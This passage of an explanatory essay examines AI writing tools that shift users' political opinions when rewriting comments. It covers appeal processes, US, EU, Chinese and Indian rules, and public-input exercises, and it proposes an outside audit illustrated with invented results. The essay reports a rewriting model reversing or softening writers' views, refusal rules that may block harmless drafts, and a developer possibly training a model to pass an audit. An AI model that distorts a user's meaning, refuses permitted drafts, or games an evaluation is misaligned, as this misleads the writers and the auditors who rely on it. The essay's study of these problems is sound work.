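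When the tool refuses to rewrite a draft, the writer needs to know why and be able to appeal to a person who can overrule the refusal. The platform should count successful appeals by side of the issue and by language. A high rate of successful appeals in one group would suggest that the refusal rule is blocking harmless drafts.

Commercial incentives mostly work against all this, because the British writers preferred the more distorting paragraphs. Users also rarely notice distortion, so they can't easily punish a company for it.

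This incentive can change, though. LinkedIn replaced full rewriting with proofreading because it worried about generic posts, which bother readers. Platforms need readers as much as writers, and readers may lose interest in a thread if they stop believing that the comments express what people think. A requirement that applied to every platform would also help, because no company would lose users to a competitor with a more flattering tool.

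### What governments require

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in US federal procurement. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must write the principles into contracts and obtain documents such as the vendor's usage policy, along with a way for users to report bad output.

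The order's examples of ideological dogma, including diversity, equity and inclusion, all come from one side of American politics. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's even-handedness results in the context of the administration's campaign. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Without one, vendors have to guess what an agency will accept.

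The order does not cover a private comment box. If an agency bought a rewriting tool, faithful rewriting would comply, because an opinion that came from the writer's draft would be one the user had asked for. But the neutrality rule concerns what developers do intentionally, and nobody appears to have intended GPT-4 to replace Tradition with Universalism. The drift that the experiments found could therefore fall outside the rule.

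The EU's AI Act has no general requirement of political neutrality. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Softening a comment would seldom cause that much harm, but a tool that a government had secretly tuned to change opinions before a vote might.

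The Act's transparency article, which generally applies from August 2, 2026, is more relevant. It requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. (The European Commission had proposed extra months for systems already on the market.) The article exempts tools that assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A proofreading tool should qualify, but one that reverses opinions would struggle to. A provider relying on the exemption therefore has a legal reason to measure changes in meaning. The mark is meant for software and wouldn't show a reader that the writer had meant the opposite. A separate duty to label published text on matters of public interest doesn't apply to people writing in a private capacity.

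China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security, undermines national unity or promotes ethnic hatred. They also tell providers to prevent discrimination by belief, sex and other characteristics. Under the accompanying security standard, at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a should-refuse list. Labeling rules that took effect in September 2025 cover generated text. A rewriting tool for public comments would probably need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. It would also have to refuse or alter some drafts because of their political position, since the law would put these content rules ahead of fidelity to the writer.

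India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, set out seven principles, including fairness, accountability and putting people first, but don't define political neutrality. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute, and those laws may matter more to a comment tool than the guidelines do. India's criminal code punishes promoting enmity between religious groups, which could apply to some anti-Muslim comments however politely a model phrased them. The Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for users' posts only if, among other conditions, they don't modify the information they transmit. The law is unsettled on whether a rewrite that the user approved counts as modification by the platform, but a platform that rewrote comments without telling users would have a weaker defense.

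| Place | Working standard | Who must comply | Consequence for a comment rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No intentional ideological slant that the user didn't ask for | Vendors selling models to federal agencies | None for private sites; faithful rewriting is acceptable in federal purchases |
| European Union | No harmful manipulation; detectable marking of generated text | Providers and professional users | Marking, unless the tool only edits or keeps the meaning |
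| China | Conformity with state values; no discrimination | Providers serving the public | Labels, probable assessment and filing, refusal of some political views |
| India | Fairness and accountability as voluntary principles, plus existing law | Mostly platforms, through existing law | Care with religious hostility; possible loss of protection for altered posts |

None of these rules directly requires anyone to check whether a rewriting tool preserves people's opinions. They also use "neutral" and "harmful" so differently that a single global setting could not follow all of them closely. A platform that applied the strictest rule everywhere would give Americans a tool shaped partly by Chinese restrictions.

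Governments are poorly placed to choose the values. The American order shows how a definition of neutrality can depend on the party in power, and China's measures don't aim at neutrality between political views. A government can avoid this problem by holding companies to their claims about their products. If a company says a button improves tone but the button reverses the writer's opinion, a consumer-protection agency can act against the false description without deciding who is right about marriage. Such enforcement would not help a writer whose government bans the opinion itself.

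### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a model. In the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organizers turned the statements with broad support into principles. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's existing one, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

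Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. The two did about equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the issue positively where the other might refuse. That may be an improvement in a chatbot, but in a rewriting tool it resembles what GPT-4 did to the comments opposing same-sex marriage.

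The sample was American, so it included no residents of India or other countries where people would use the model. The method was also designed to adopt only principles with broad agreement, so statements that divided the participants, such as those on whether to put individual liberty or collective welfare first, did not become rules. This is sensible for producing a shared document, but it gives little guidance on divisive issues, where the lack of agreement is the reason for asking.

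OpenAI has run similar exercises under the name collective alignment. *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In August 2025 the company published a comparison of the Model Spec with the views of just over 1,000 people from roughly 20 countries, who had ranked possible answers to value-laden questions. They mostly agreed with the document, and where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others. The direct result was a revised Model Spec, which could affect models only through later training.

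Surveying twenty countries is a clear improvement on surveying one. But 1,000 people spread evenly across them would be only 50 per country, too few to show the separate views of groups such as Indian Muslims and Indian opponents of same-sex marriage. In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

A public panel could be more useful if it considered how the writing tool should behave instead of the issues themselves. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage might agree on how many altered opinions to tolerate and which insults the tool should refuse to polish, even though they won't agree on marriage. The panel should include people the comments describe, and each group should vote separately. The platform would need to commit in advance to following the result or publicly explaining why it hadn't.

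### An audit of the button

An audit can check what the rules and promises achieve. For example, if a platform offers its button in the United States and India, an independent team could test it on same-sex marriage in American English, Indian English, Hindi and Tamil.

1. In each setting, the team pays supporters, opponents and people with qualified views to write comments in their own words. Translated drafts would not do, because they carry over the arguments of the original country.
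2. It pairs supporters' drafts with opponents' drafts that are equally firm, civil and long. If opponents' comments then change more, their rudeness can't be the explanation.
3. It runs every draft through the live button, with the platform's real prompt and default settings.
4. Readers who speak the language and share the writer's position rate each text's support for same-sex marriage from 0 to 100. They see one version only and don't know whether it is the draft or the rewrite.
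5. Other readers from the same side label the values in both versions and say whether they would give those reasons themselves. People from the group written about check for demeaning claims that the tool has added.

People who hold a view are the best judges of whether a text expresses it as they would. An outsider may accept a caricature of a religious argument that a believer would recognize. Researchers have already used readers' judgments to measure slant. Andrew Hall, who worked on the survey of perceived bias in 24 models, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that user perceptions give policymakers "a way to start evaluating bias". Partisans can also see hostility where there is none, so the team should include rewrites by careful human editors among the texts they judge. If readers find as much distortion in those, they are misjudging the texts.

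Asking people only which version they prefer would not be enough. When Shahid and colleagues asked opponents of same-sex marriage, their preferences were almost evenly split, even though the stance had often changed.

Softening is the rewrite's support rating minus the draft's for an opponent's draft, and the draft's rating minus the rewrite's for a supporter's. The team should report the average softening and the gap in softening between the two sides, as these invented results show.

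| Tool | Softening, opponents | Softening, supporters | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Tool A is biased against opponents. Tool B treats the sides equally but misrepresents both, so it would score as highly as Tool C on a test of even-handedness alone. The team should also report the share of rewrites that change the writer's position in either direction. Softening has no clear meaning for people with qualified views, so readers should check whether the rewrite keeps each qualification.

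The number of drafts depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. If the tool changes the opinion in a share *p*₁ of opponents' drafts and *p*₂ of supporters' drafts, the number needed on each side is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For rates of 13% and 3%, *n* is 112, but for 5% and 3% it is about 1,500. An audit of ordinary size will therefore find serious unfairness but miss slight unfairness, and auditors who report no difference should say so.

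With 112 drafts for each of three positions in four settings, the team needs 1,344 drafts. If five readers rate both versions of each draft, that makes 13,440 ratings, or 224 hours of work at a minute each. Writing the drafts at ten minutes each would take another 224 hours. A large platform can easily afford this, but it may have more trouble finding 112 Tamil speakers for each position.

Five ratings per text are enough to estimate the average shift across many comments, but not the shift for a single comment. If individual ratings of the same text typically differ from their average by 20 points, the measured shift for one comment has a standard error of about 13 points. For the average across 112 comments, the standard error from this source is about 1.2 points. The team should show the original and the rewrite to more readers before counting any one rewrite as a failure.

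The team should repeat the audit whenever the platform changes its model or prompt. The existing ratings of the drafts remain valid, so a repeat needs only 6,720 new ratings. The team should keep most of the drafts secret and replace some each time, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass the audit. It can publish its method, its results for each group and, with the writers' permission, a few failures.

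The developer and the platform shouldn't audit the tool themselves, but they can pay for an outside audit and give the auditors access. Anthropic is working with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech and the Foundation for American Innovation, on a review of how its models handle free expression. The button's auditors should include people trusted by both supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage. The platform should agree beforehand on what happens if the tool fails. For example, if a new model changes too many opinions in Hindi, Hindi speakers could keep the previous model, or get proofreading only, until a later version passes.
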